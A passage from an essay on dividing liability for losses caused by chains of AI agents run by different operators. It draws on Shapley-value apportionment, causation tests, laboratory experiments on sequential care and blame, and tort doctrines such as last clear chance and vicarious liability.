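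The shortcut also works when an orchestrator hands work to several agents that don't depend on each other. *Axiomatic analysis of liability problems with rooted-tree networks in tort law* (Oishi, van der Laan and van den Brink, 2022) extends the game from a line to a branching tree. If the orchestrator's error costs 20 and two separate branches add 40 and 60, the orchestrator's operator pays its own 20 plus half of each branch's increment, for a total of 70. The operators of the two branch agents pay 20 and 30.

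### What the formula implies for the last actor

Many chains do no harm until the final step, when a payment leaves the account or a drone drops a package. If the whole loss of 120 occurs at the end, and proper behaviour by any one of the three operators would have prevented it, each pays 40, regardless of who acted last.

Ferey and Dehez also call a division of the loss unobjectionable if every party, and every group of parties, pays for at least the harm it would have caused without the others and at most the harm it added to theirs. In the chain with increments of 20, 40 and 60, the third operator can owe no more than 60, so a last-actor rule that charges it 120 fails this test. The first operator can owe anything from 20 to 120. In a sequential game, it is therefore always unobjectionable to charge the first party the whole loss, but the last party can be charged all of it only if the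 earlier acts did no harm of their own.

When there is a single final loss, every division is within the range, including one that charges the last operator everything. An argument for a last-actor rule must therefore rest on something other than causation, such as fault or incentives. Winter's basic model, in which the last party needs the largest stake, is one such argument.

The formula's result also depends on what counts as a party. An orchestrator often acts first and last. If it and one subagent together cause a single loss of 120, dividing the loss by operator assigns 60 to each, while dividing it by act assigns 80 to the orchestrator's operator, whose agent performed two of the three acts. Counting operators seems right because they pay, but then a company could change everyone's shares by moving one of its agents into a subsidiary.

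### Principles that lead to the formula

The same division can be derived without averaging over imaginary orders. Ferey and Dehez prove that, in a sequential game, only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions: the payments cover the whole loss, a party that does no immediate harm pays the same as the next party, and harm done before a party acted doesn't affect what it pays.

The proof works backwards from the last party. If only the last act did harm, the second condition requires all three parties to pay the same, so the last party pays 20 of the 60. The third condition keeps that payment at 20 when the earlier acts also did harm. The same reasoning then fixes the second party's payment, and the first party pays the rest.

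Other formulas fail the third condition. The nucleolus, which gives priority to the most dissatisfied group, divides the loss of 120 into 55, 35 and 30. If the second operator's error had added 20 instead of 40, the third operator would pay about 27 instead of 30, even though its own error would have done the same harm.

A fuller set of five principles covers cases where several parties act at the same stage or some parties were careful. A party pays if and only if it was careless and harm occurred at its stage or later. The careless parties together cover all the harm that any of them caused, directly or indirectly. Careless parties at the same stage pay equal amounts, and nobody's payment depends on earlier harm. If a stage does no harm of its own, merging it with the next one changes nobody's payment. Only one rule satisfies all five principles, and it splits the harm added at each stage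 equally among the careless parties at that stage or earlier. If the second operator in the example was careful, it pays nothing, the first pays 90 and the third pays 30.

### Misconduct and the Restatement's two steps

A judge may well reject equal treatment, since one operator may have ignored repeated warnings while another made a small mistake. Ferey and Dehez therefore allow the parties to be weighted differently. If the weights in the three-agent chain are 20%, 20% and 60%, the third operator pays 60% of the last increment, or 36. The first two pay 12 each towards that increment and split the previous one equally, because their weights are equal. The totals are 52, 32 and 36.

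The English Court of Appeal divided damages this way in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). An employee with a leg weakened by polio fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court held the bank liable for £53,945 for the fall. It split the further £112,008 for the amputation, with the bank owing 25% and the hospital trust 75%.

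The American Law Institute, whose restatements summarise American law for judges, drafted its Restatement (Third) on apportionment in response to the nearly universal adoption of comparative liability. The Restatement recommends that a jury first divide the damages by causation until it can't divide them further, and then assign percentages of responsibility for each part. Suppose a driver hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets a door open, and a passenger falls out. The jury estimates the injuries the passenger would have suffered with the door closed, and the driver alone pays for those. The driver and the manufacturer pay for the rest in proportion to their responsibility. A single set of percentages for the whole loss could make the manufacturer pay for injuries that its latch did not cause.

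Ferey and Dehez claim that the weighted Shapley value is the legal counterpart of these two steps. The totals do match, but this is weaker evidence for the formula than it may seem, because for every unobjectionable division, whatever the court's reasons for it, some set of weights gives the same totals. Suppose a jury splits the second increment 70/30 and the third 30/50/20. The operators then owe 66, 42 and 12. Weights of about 42%, 38% and 20% give the same totals, but the jury did not choose those percentages.

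The two steps could still improve a rule of fixed shares. The rule could apply its percentages to each increment of the loss instead of the whole, counting only the operators whose agents had acted by then. No operator would then pay for harm that occurred before its agent acted.

### When causal shares give good incentives

Ferey and Dehez look for a fair way to divide a loss after the harm has happened, and warn that this division may not give the best incentives. Lando and Schweizer (2021) study incentives in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*. They begin with the usual legal test, but-for causation, under which a careless party pays only for harm that its own care would have prevented.

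In their example, two firms can each spend 49 to keep a pollutant out of a river. If one firm pollutes, fish worth 70 die, and if both do, fish worth 100 die. Both firms should spend the money. But if each firm owes only the harm it could have prevented by itself, each owes 30 when both pollute, and neither has a reason to spend 49. Under the Shapley value, each firm owes the average of 70, the harm it would do alone, and 30, the harm it adds to the other's. That average is 50, so each firm prefers to spend 49.

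A broader test of causation also solves the problem. Under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, an act is a cause of an injury if it belongs to a set of acts that was enough to produce the injury but would not have been enough without that act. If three people push a car over a cliff and any two could have done it, no single push was necessary, but all three pass the test. The test identifies causes but doesn't set anyone's share. In the three-agent chain, all three operators caused the last increment, the first two caused the second, and only the first caused the initial loss. The Shapley value splits each increment among these same groups.

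Lando and Schweizer show that both approaches give efficient incentives because the careless parties together pay for all the harm that their carelessness adds. Carelessness is wasteful when it saves the parties less in total than the harm it adds, so at least one of them would then do better to take care and owe nothing. Under these conditions the exact shares don't affect whether people take care, so precision about causation matters mostly for fairness.

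The result holds only if liability depends on negligence, courts set the standard of care correctly, and the victim receives full compensation. The parties must also act at the same time or without knowing each other's choices. Lando and Schweizer address sequential choice only in a footnote, which extends the result to cases where the second party's duty doesn't depend on what the first did. The payment example doesn't meet that condition because the last operator only has to check after a warning, and if it checks, there are no damages to divide.

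Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) are less favourable to the Shapley value in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In their model of agents that cooperate on a series of decisions, the Shapley value fails a condition they call "performance-incentivizing", while a related formula, the Banzhaf index, may assign agents too much blame. Their method avoids these faults by deliberately assigning too little blame. That may suit engineers trying to improve a system, but as a rule for damages it would leave the victim with part of the loss.

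The two approaches also differ when one error cancels another. In Lando and Schweizer's example, a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse forgets to give it. The patient survives but suffers a setback from lack of treatment. The NESS test makes the nurse liable because giving the drug would have avoided that particular setback, but the Shapley value makes the doctor liable because the nurse's mistake prevented a much greater loss. In a chain of agents, a failed payment could likewise hide an earlier agent's choice of the wrong account.

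### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an outcome came to depending on one act. They give each act that was a cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on that act. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each winning voter has a degree of 1.

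In the three-agent chain, the full loss of 120 depended on every error, so each operator has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 3 rather than 1, so they can't be used directly as shares. If a court instead divided each increment of the loss in proportion to the degrees for that increment, the operators would again pay 60, 40 and 20.

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it could have expected to bear, given what it knew before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and no one knows which, only one marksman is responsible for the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court could instead base the calculation on what a party should have known. An operator whose agent could not detect that an earlier check had failed would then bear less blame than one whose agent received a warning. This could give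 courts a more principled way to choose weights for misconduct.

But the results depend on the causal model. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first, the successful thrower's degree of responsibility is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows the second rock to miss. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a refinement that accounts for what is normal or typical. Opposing experts could easily disagree about what is normal for AI agents, too.

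### Facts that a log does not contain

Three operators can form seven possible groups of wrongdoers, each with its own value of v(S). A log of the run shows the harm for only one of them, the group that actually erred. Ferey and Dehez need only the three increments, which are often observable, because they assume that no later harm would have happened without the earlier errors. In a chain of AI agents, however, a later agent might have failed even without those errors.

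Suppose one agent passes on a wrong figure and a second agent, which should have checked it, loses 120. If the second agent would have handled a correct figure properly, each operator owes 60 under the Shapley value. If the second agent would have lost 60 on average even with a correct figure, the first operator owes 30 and the second owes 90, though the log could be identical in both cases.

Correcting one line of the log also means accounting for how the later lines would have changed. As the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) explains, an agent's action often affects the outcome through other agents' later responses, which would have been different if the action had been different. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads the log and looks for the earliest decisive error. The model never reruns the task with that error corrected, so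 its answer is a judgement about what would have happened.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents software that runs alternatives by repeating a step under the same policy and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It uses a Shapley estimate when steps interact. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a reporting standard should include such runs. To repeat a run fairly, an investigator would need the same version of each model, the original state of its tools and databases, and the messages between agents. In a chain of several companies, some of this will belong to a competitor or no longer exist.

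*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes calculating contributions from the actual run alone. The result equals the Shapley value when agents solve independent parts of a problem and their outputs don't interact. The paper tests this with three agents answering separate parts of medical questions. A chain where each agent builds on the last one's work does not meet that condition.

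In *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026) model a supply network in which a company that can't meet all its commitments chooses one contract to cancel, the company affected does the same, and so on down the network. They look for liability rules that use only actual losses rather than counterfactuals, lead companies to the cheapest chain of cancellations, and leave no pair of companies with a reason to collude. If the rules must also divide larger losses in the same proportions as smaller ones, the only ones that qualify give each company a fixed percentage of the total. Any company with a choice of contracts to cancel must pay something, even when the cancellations bypass it.

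An orchestrator that chooses which agent gets a task faces a similar decision. But fixed percentages work in this model because choosing costs nothing, so a company that bears any part of the total wants that total to be as small as possible. Fixed percentages failed in the payment example because checks cost money. The result also doesn't apply to a simple line of companies, where there is no path to choose.

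When nobody can establish the counterfactuals, Lando and Schweizer find that holding the careless parties jointly liable for the harm they caused together still gives the right incentives under their conditions, though a company that contributed little may pay too much. The Restatement, as Lando and Schweizer read it, requires the victim to prove only that a defendant's negligence caused some of the damage. The defendant must then supply evidence for dividing the damage or be treated as the cause of all of it. Such a rule gives an operator a financial reason to keep records that let others rerun its agent.

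## Laboratory experiments on sequential care and blame

The models predict that the first operator in a chain will spend little on care if it can count on a later one to prevent the harm. When people were put in this position in experiments, with modest sums of real money at stake, they were more careful than predicted.

*Several liability with sequential care* (Jacob, Lambert and Peterle, 2022) reports an experiment in which paired subjects could each invest money to make an accident less likely. One subject invested first, and then the other chose how much to invest. If the accident happened, they shared the liability, equally in some treatments and unequally in others. The experimenters also varied the subjects' starting wealth, so that in some pairs one subject might be unable to pay their share.

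First movers invested much more than predicted and did not fully use the advantage of going first. Second movers reciprocated, although they would have profited most by investing less when the first mover had invested a lot. Such reciprocity can improve safety, but it may also lead second movers to be careless when first movers are.

Jacob and colleagues also found that unequal shares may restore the first mover's incentive to invest. No fixed percentage could do this in the payment example, because the late check caught every error and left no loss to share. In the experiment, investment made an accident less likely but did not rule it out, so a first mover with a larger share still risked a loss.

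### Punishment and reward

An older experiment, which did not involve liability, shows in more detail how second movers respond. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) gave each of 192 people at the University of Nottingham 17 tokens a round. Players could keep their tokens or put them into an account that paid both members of a pair. Each additional token in the account earned less, so one player's contribution made the other's less worthwhile, as with two checks for the same error. The computer formed new pairs at random in each of the 15 rounds, and one player in each pair always gained more from the account than the other.

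In one treatment, the player who gained less moved first. Theory predicted that this player would contribute nothing and the other would contribute 15 tokens, but this happened in only 4% of games. Second movers chose the most profitable reply in 25% of games, contributed more than that in 26% and less in 49%. When they contributed less, it was mostly to punish first movers who had contributed two tokens or fewer. Punishment became more common as players gained experience, while rewards became rarer.

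Another treatment reversed the roles, so that the theory predicted a contribution of 15 tokens from the first mover and none from the second. This time the prediction was very accurate. Second movers were willing to punish a partner who contributed nothing but did little to reward one who contributed a lot. If the same holds for liability, first movers take extra care because they fear a careless response, and a careful operator can't expect much in return.

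Punishment was also cheap for the second mover. Under the payoff formula for the first of these treatments, a second mover who responded to a contribution of zero by contributing 10 tokens instead of 15 gave up about 34 pence and cost the first mover about £1.90.

### When one firm cannot pay

Jacob and colleagues found that first movers invested too much when the second mover was insolvent. The formulas in a related experiment, *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2021), help to explain why. In that experiment, two firms, X and Y, cause a harm of 500 × e^(−0.1(I_X + I_Y)), where I_X and I_Y are their investments in safety. A firm that invests I earns 100 − 10 × e^(0.1 × I), and damages can come out of its starting wealth but not these earnings.

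Suppose the firms share the harm equally and both can pay. If they choose at the same time, each invests 10.7 and the harm is 58. If X chooses first and both are selfish, the formulas give 6.1 for X and 13.0 for Y, and the harm rises to 74.

If Y has only 55 to lose, it would rather invest nothing and go bankrupt than invest 13.0, so X has to raise its investment to about 8.6 to make it worthwhile for Y to stay solvent. If Y has only 20, X can't induce it to invest at all. X then invests 16.1 under several liability, and 19.6 under joint and several liability because it must also cover what Y can't pay.

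In the experiment, the firms chose at the same time. Garcia and colleagues recruited 240 students in Strasbourg, who played 20 rounds under one of the two rules and one of three combinations of wealth. The table gives each prediction followed by the observed average. Welfare is the firms' wealth and earnings minus the harm.

| Wealth of X and Y | Liability | X invests | Y invests | Harm | Welfare |
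|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 20 | Joint and several | 19.6; 15.9 | 0; 3.1 | 71; 104 | 189; 162 |
| 120 and 20 | Several | 16.1; 15.5 | 0; 0.9 | 100; 108 | 180; 171 |
| 120 and 55 | Joint and several | 10.7; 13.1 | 10.7; 9.0 | 58; 62 | 258; 248 |
| 120 and 55 | Several | 10.7; 12.6 | 10.7; 7.8 | 58; 78 | 258; 236 |
| 80 and 20 | Joint and several | 0; 2.1 | 0; 0.6 | 500; 423 | −220; −149 |
| 80 and 20 | Several | 0; 3.4 | 0; 1.4 | 500; 394 | −220; −123 |

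In theory, joint and several liability works better when one firm is insolvent, but several liability did better in the laboratory. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to the poorer players' investments, which cost more than they saved. The averages suggest a different explanation. If every player had invested the average amount for their role, welfare would have been about 203 under joint and several liability and 185 under several liability. Joint and several liability did worse because its players' choices varied much more, and under these formulas erratic choices greatly reduce welfare. Companies that calculate their investments may be less erratic, in which case joint and several liability could do better, as theory predicts.

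The welfare figures also don't account for who bears the harm. At the predicted investments, a victim under several liability recovers 70 of a loss of 100, because X pays its half and Y has only 20. Under joint and several liability, the loss is smaller, at 71, and the victim recovers all of it.

When both firms could pay, joint and several liability produced less harm and higher welfare, although theory predicted no difference between the rules. It may have done better because the firm with 55 could still go bankrupt if both firms invested too little, and its partner would then have had to cover the shortfall.

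Garcia and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for industries in which firms must hold enough capital, and several liability elsewhere. For chains of AI agents, their results support a capital requirement more strongly than either rule, because harm varied much more with the firms' ability to pay than with the liability rule. Observed harm was around 400 when neither firm could pay, just over 100 when one could, and between 62 and 78 when both could.

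### What seems fair and what deters

A liability rule that seems fair can still fail to deter harm. In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) ran experiments with over 200 subjects in groups of five. In each group, four subjects chose independently between a harmless activity and a better-paid one that wiped out the fifth person's earnings. Under the liability rule, those who chose the harmful activity split the victim's compensation equally, so the activity was unprofitable if one or two people chose it but profitable if three or four did.

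In the version without a story about factories, very few subjects were willing to take part in the activity alone or with one other person, but 92% were willing if two others joined in, and 96% if three did. As more people took part, the deterrent weakened and subjects rated the activity as fairer to everyone, including the victim.

Dillbary and colleagues conclude that group liability can encourage wrongdoing. It did in their experiment, but a group of three or four could compensate the victim in full and still profit, so it isn't obvious that the law should deter the activity. It is more worrying that the vast majority of participants also chose the harmful activity when they didn't know what the others would do, and so risked a loss. Splitting liability equally among the operators in a chain of agents could create a similar problem, because a company could reduce its share by bringing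 in more companies.

Who receives the money also affects how much care people take. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) found that subjects spent substantially more on preventing accidents when they would owe damages than when they would pay an equal fine, although standard theory predicts no difference. This is a small reason to worry that if the state collected the $200 charge per flagged error in the payment example, people might treat it as a fine and take less care.

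The effect of disclosure may depend on how the law divides the loss. *Information disclosure under liability*, by Jacob, Lambert and colleagues, reports an experiment on groups whose members could each help prevent a common loss. Disclosing information increased contributions when members bore equal shares of the loss, but not when they bore proportional shares. Logs that operators can see during a run might likewise encourage care when each operator's share is fixed.

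### Whom observers blame

People who judge an accident from outside have no money at stake, so their answers show which rules the public might accept, not which rules make operators careful. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews this research. One of the best-documented findings is that people tend to single out the cause closest to the outcome, which favours a last-actor rule. But when a human act and a natural event both contribute, people tend to choose the free and deliberate human act, as the legal theorists Hart and Honoré observed. In a chain of only AI agents, the last such act may be the user's instruction or an operator's decision to deploy an agent, several steps before the harm, so observers might disregard the last agent.

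Acting last can also reduce blame. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, asked people to assign responsibility in team challenges where the players took turns. If the team's result was certain before the last player acted, observers gave that player less blame for a loss and less credit for a win. In a second experiment, observers did this only if the player knew the result was settled. Even then, they blamed a poor performance more than a good one. A rule that always blames the last actor would therefore conflict with common intuition when an earlier agent had already made the harm unavoidable.

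In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020), participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a second driver shared control. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both a human and a machine made errors, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on the makers of automated cars. By the same logic, a person who clicks "approve" on a faulty payment might take blame that belongs partly to the company whose agent prepared it.

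People don't always blame machines less than humans. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), participants judged bail decisions in which a human or an AI system acted as adviser or decision-maker, and blamed humans and AI systems to a similar degree. The 2026 review describes a study of everyday collaboration in which people held the AI more responsible. But it also cites Stuart and Kneer (2021), whose participants blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same agricultural decision. These results vary too much to support a general rule about how people divide blame between humans and AI.

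Most of these experiments also measure how much people blame the machine, while a liability rule determines which company is liable. The two judgments can affect each other. According to the review, Joo (2024) found that people who perceive a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. An operator might therefore escape some criticism by giving its agent a name and a personality, although this would not reduce the damages it owes under a positional rule.

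### From students to companies and software

Experiments with students who earn about €20 in an hour can show that people don't always behave as a model predicts and can help compare rules under otherwise equal conditions, but they can't show how much a company would spend on testing. Companies have more money at stake and more practice, and in the experiment by Garcia and colleagues, practice removed much of the apparent generosity. When neither firm could pay and liability was several, average investment fell from 7.6 in the first round to 0.2 in the last among richer players, and from 8.1 to 0.1 among poorer ones. Experience did not remove every departure from the prediction, though. When both firms could pay under joint and several liability, richer players still invested 12.4 in the last round and poorer ones 9.1.

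The companies in a chain may also have a commercial relationship, which the paired students lacked. *Multiple Tortfeasors in High-Risk Activities* (Jacob and Lovat, 2026) analyses firms that use another firm's input or technology and argues that this relationship may itself change both firms' incentives to control risk.

Reciprocity could matter a lot in the payment example if the operators split the loss equally and the payment agent's operator can see whether the orchestrator made its $10 check. If the orchestrator skipped that check and a payment is flagged, the payment agent's operator could retaliate by skipping its own $200 check. It would then bear half of the $500 expected loss, so retaliating would cost it only $50 more than checking would, while the orchestrator's operator would bear the other $250. The orchestrator's operator therefore has a reason to make the early check if it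 expects retaliation more than one time in five. An equal split could then bring the total cost down to $30, instead of the $40 that the model of selfish operators predicts.

People might well retaliate that often, judging by the students in Nottingham. Language models may imitate some of this behaviour because they learn from human writing, but an agent optimised to minimise the cost of each payment would not spend $50 on retaliation. Other operators would soon learn that they could skip their checks. The payment agent's operator could program it to refuse anyway, which might be worthwhile if the same companies deal with each other every day. The companies could write this commercial threat into a contract.

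Under a last-actor rule, retaliating by refusing the late check would be useless even for a human, because it would cost the payment agent's operator an extra $300 on average and the orchestrator's operator nothing.

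## How tort law has assigned blame in sequences of acts

Courts have dealt with sequences of careless acts for more than two centuries. At different times they have put the loss on whoever acted last, put it on whoever was in charge, or divided it among everyone at fault. Most of these cases involve injured people or damaged property. Courts are much less willing to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, so a customer whose money goes to the wrong account will often have to rely on a contract or a statute.

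### The last wrongdoer

In *Vicars v. Wilcocks* (1806), a man falsely accused a worker of taking his employer's property, and the employer wrongfully dismissed the worker. The worker sued his accuser and lost. Abraham and White, in *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse*, trace the "last wrongdoer" rule to this English case. Under that rule, when two people wrongfully contributed to an injury, only the later one was liable. The rule's appeal seems to have been certainty, because a court that holds only one party liable doesn't have to weigh one wrong against another.

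In his American treatise on negligence (1874), Francis Wharton justified the last wrongdoer rule differently, arguing that an independent wrongdoer who came between the first party's negligence and the injury broke the chain of causation. His argument ended up weakening the rule, because courts could now ask whether the first party should have foreseen the second party's carelessness, and often it should have. In *Burrows v. March Gas & Coke* (1872), a company's negligence let gas fill a shop, and the court held the company liable for the explosion even though someone else had carried a lighted candle inside. Most American courts abandoned the rule around this time.

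The narrower doctrine of superseding cause survives. A later wrongful act frees the earlier wrongdoer from liability if they could not reasonably have foreseen it. In a New York case from 1962, *McLaughlin v. Mine Safety Appliances*, a company sold heated blocks for treating people with hypothermia. The label didn't clearly warn users to leave the insulation on, but the company had told firefighters to do so in a training course. One firefighter forgot and severely burned a victim. The court held that his negligence superseded the company's.

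An orchestrator's operator will rarely be able to use this defence. If the orchestrator gives a payment agent a wrong account number to use, the operator can hardly argue that the agent's use of it was unforeseeable. The defence looks stronger if the orchestrator marked the number as doubtful and the payment agent ignored the mark.

### Last clear chance

The doctrine of last clear chance grew out of *Davies v. Mann*, an 1842 English case that Whitney excerpts for an economics course. The owner of a donkey had tied its front feet together and left it to graze on a public highway. A wagon with three horses came down a slope at "a smartish pace", its driver some distance behind the horses, and killed the donkey. The trial judge told the jury to find for the donkey's owner if the driver could have prevented the accident with ordinary care, even if leaving the donkey there was illegal. The jury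 awarded 40 shillings. The appeal judges upheld that instruction, reasoning that otherwise a man could justify driving over somebody asleep in the road. The driver was an employee, so his employer had to pay.

The decision mattered because under another English rule, contributory negligence, victims who had carelessly contributed to their own injury recovered nothing. Courts traced that rule to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). Later courts and writers read *Davies* as an exception: a careless victim who could no longer escape the danger could still recover full damages from a defendant who negligently missed a last clear chance to prevent the harm.

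Contributory negligence and last clear chance were both all-or-nothing rules. Sullivan (1975) explains in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* that when California codified its law in 1872, the common law had no technique for dividing damages by fault, so the legislature included last clear chance to soften contributory negligence. Suppose a victim loses $10,000 and is 40% at fault. The victim recovers nothing under contributory negligence, the full $10,000 under last clear chance, and $6,000 under comparative fault.

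In the California case, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic, and a taxi travelling at an unsafe speed hit her car. The trial court denied her any damages because she had been negligent too. The state's supreme court replaced that rule with comparative fault, as 25 states had already done by statute, and abolished the last clear chance exception. Sullivan reasoned that once careless victims could recover in proportion to fault, keeping the exception would only give some of them a windfall.

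According to Abraham and White, most courts that have considered whether to keep last clear chance have dropped it, even in states that still deny damages to a victim who was more at fault than the defendant. Keeping it there could have led to strange results. A victim who was 60% at fault might recover the whole loss through last clear chance, while one who was 40% at fault recovered only 60%.

This history gives little support to a last-actor rule for AI agents. Last clear chance protected careless victims from a harsh defence, and a customer who played no part in a chain's work doesn't need that protection. In 1908, the legal scholar Francis Bohlen described the doctrine as a matter of policy rather than causation, because both parties' negligence had caused the accident. The doctrine also weakens the first party's reason to be careful, as Shavell's model shows.

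### The driver behind

The modern rule for rear-end collisions also starts by blaming the last actor, but evidence can change the result. In *Shedden v. Yellow Cab*, a Florida case from 1958, a couple had been waiting in traffic for two to three minutes when a taxi hit them from behind, and nobody explained why. The trial judge ruled for the taxi company because the couple had no evidence that its driver was negligent, but an appeal court ordered a new trial. In *Birge v. Charron*, Labarga (2012) explains that Florida courts presume the rear driver's negligence was the sole cause of such a collision, because the driver in front usually can't see what happened.

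Crystal Charron was a passenger on a motorcycle that flipped over as its driver tried to avoid hitting Warren Birge's car. Some of the evidence suggested that Birge had braked hard at 35 miles an hour on a clear road for no reason. The trial court nevertheless applied the presumption that the rear driver is at fault and rejected Charron's claim against Birge. Florida's supreme court disagreed, holding that the presumption disappears once a jury could reasonably find from the evidence that the front driver was negligent. The jury then divides the fault without it.

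Labarga accepts that the presumption also reinforces the duty to keep a safe distance. But the law is meant to make every driver take care, including those in front, who shouldn't stop suddenly for no reason. In the payment example, too, the cost is lowest only when both operators check.

The presumption makes sense on the road because the rear driver usually knows the relevant facts, such as the distance to the car ahead and the state of the brakes. The last agent in a chain may have only the information another agent passed to it. If the account number was already wrong at that point, the orchestrator's operator is more likely to have evidence of how that happened. A presumption based on access to evidence should therefore apply to the operator whose records can explain the error, who won't always be the operator of the last agent.

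Lawmakers would also have to decide how easily an operator can rebut the presumption. Florida's rear-end presumption disappears once there is enough contrary evidence for a jury to consider. Presumptions that serve a strong social policy, such as the one that a child is legitimate, remain in force until the opposing party disproves them. Under a rule like Florida's, the payment agent's operator might need only a log showing that the orchestrator supplied the wrong number. Under the stronger kind of presumption, the operator would have to persuade the court that its own agent was not at fault.

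### The party in charge

Vicarious liability let Nga Li sue the taxi company as well as the driver, and it applies even if the employer was careful. The usual justifications are that employers control the work, profit from it and can generally afford to pay. The rule also gives them a financial reason to choose, train and supervise their staff well.

People who hire independent contractors, such as builders, normally escape this liability because the contractor decides how to do the work, and can buy insurance and include the cost in its price. But the exceptions are broad. Clients are liable if they carelessly choose an incompetent contractor, or carelessly direct a part of the work they kept control of.

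Clients may also be liable for the contractor's carelessness when the work is unusually dangerous or the law doesn't let them delegate a duty. In *Bower v. Peate* (1876), an English court held a landowner liable after a contractor's excavation damaged the house next door. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver's brakes failed because a garage had repaired them badly. She had no reason to suspect a problem, but the state's supreme court held her liable for the garage's negligence.

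An orchestrator that uses another company's agent looks much more like a client than an employer. To distinguish the two, courts consider who controls the details of the work, who supplies the tools, how long the relationship lasts, whether payment is by time or by job, and whether the worker runs a separate business. The other company typically chooses the agent's model and tools and serves many customers, and the relationship may last only a few seconds. The orchestrator can specify the result but usually can't inspect or change how the agent produces it.

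The orchestrator is arguably like an employer, because it can prescribe each step in far more detail than a homeowner would for a builder and can stop the work at any moment. The more control it exercises, the stronger the case for liability on that basis. This gives operators an incentive to supervise less, since doing so might reduce their liability. A non-delegable duty would avoid the problem because the operator would be liable however little it supervised.

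Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk driver is liable, along with the driver, to the people the driver injures. According to Abraham and White, American courts first applied this rule mainly to young drivers, then extended it to adults the owner knew were dangerous. The first Restatement of Torts, published in the 1930s, covered anyone who supplied an object while knowing facts that should have alerted them to the danger. Giving payment credentials to an agent from a public directory is a little like lending someone a car, although the Restatement's rule concerned bodily harm.

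Liability of this kind would encourage operators to vet agents before giving them access. It would do less about agents with no track record, because operators would have no warning signs to ignore. Unlike a strict orchestrator rule, it wouldn't make the orchestrator's operator pay for every error.

### The captain of the ship

American courts once applied a rule very close to an orchestrator rule to surgeons. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), a hospital intern assisting an obstetrician put too much silver nitrate into a newborn's eyes. The hospital employed the intern, but Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a jury could hold the obstetrician liable. The court compared a surgeon's authority in the operating room to a captain's authority over everyone on a ship.

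One reason for the doctrine was that many hospitals were charities, and the law protected charities from negligence claims. The surgeon was often the only defendant who could pay. As courts and legislatures removed this immunity, patients could sue the hospital that employed the careless nurse or intern, so they no longer needed a special rule for surgeons.

Surgery also became more specialised. Nurses and anaesthetists used skills of their own, and a surgeon in the middle of an operation could not supervise everything they did. In *Sparger v. Worley Hospital* (1977), a case about nurses' count of surgical sponges, the Texas supreme court rejected the doctrine. It asked whether the surgeon had the right to control how the nurses did the count, not just whether the surgeon was in charge of the operation.

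Both reasons for abandoning the doctrine apply to agents. An orchestrator often delegates a task because a specialist can do it better, which makes close supervision unrealistic. And if the specialist's operator is solvent and easy to sue, the victim doesn't need to collect from the orchestrator's operator. But if the specialist's operator is anonymous, bankrupt or in a country where the victim can't enforce a judgment, the old argument for making the captain pay is much stronger.

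### Sharing the loss among defendants

Under the older common law, a defendant who had paid the victim could not make other wrongdoers contribute, because courts refused to help one wrongdoer against another. The main exception was indemnity, which shifted the entire loss to a more culpable party. In *City & County of San Francisco v. Ho Sing* (1958), a pedestrian tripped over a crack in a skylight that a property owner had built into the pavement. The city had a duty to inspect the pavement and paid a substantial part of the damages. The California Supreme Court allowed the city to recover that money from the owner.

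Courts tried to decide such cases by asking whose negligence was "active" and whose was "passive". Tobriner (1978), in *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court*, reviewed the California decisions and concluded that courts had largely failed to find a workable test. Rewording the test would not have solved the problem, because one party still had to bear the entire loss.

One of those decisions, *Ford Motor Co. v. Robert J. Poeschl, Inc.* (1971), involved a chain of companies. Ford had asked its dealers to recall certain 1964 Thunderbirds with defective brake lights. A dealer and leasing agency failed to recall a customer's leased car, and the defect caused an accident. Ford settled with the injured customer for $72,000 and asked the other companies to reimburse it. The court refused because Ford could have warned the customer directly and had therefore missed its own "last clear chance"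 to prevent the injury.

Ford came first in the chain, so a party can evidently have the last chance without acting last. The dealer and the leasing agency could also have warned the customer, and the court was uneasy about letting them escape the loss. It thought sharing the loss would encourage responsibility throughout the chain, but California law did not allow such sharing at the time.

In *American Motorcycle*, a teenager named Glen Gregos sued the organisers of a cross-country race for novices after his spine was crushed while competing. One organiser wanted to claim against his parents for letting him enter. The California Supreme Court kept joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover full damages from any party at fault, but changed the law so that a party that paid the victim could recover from the others in proportion to fault.

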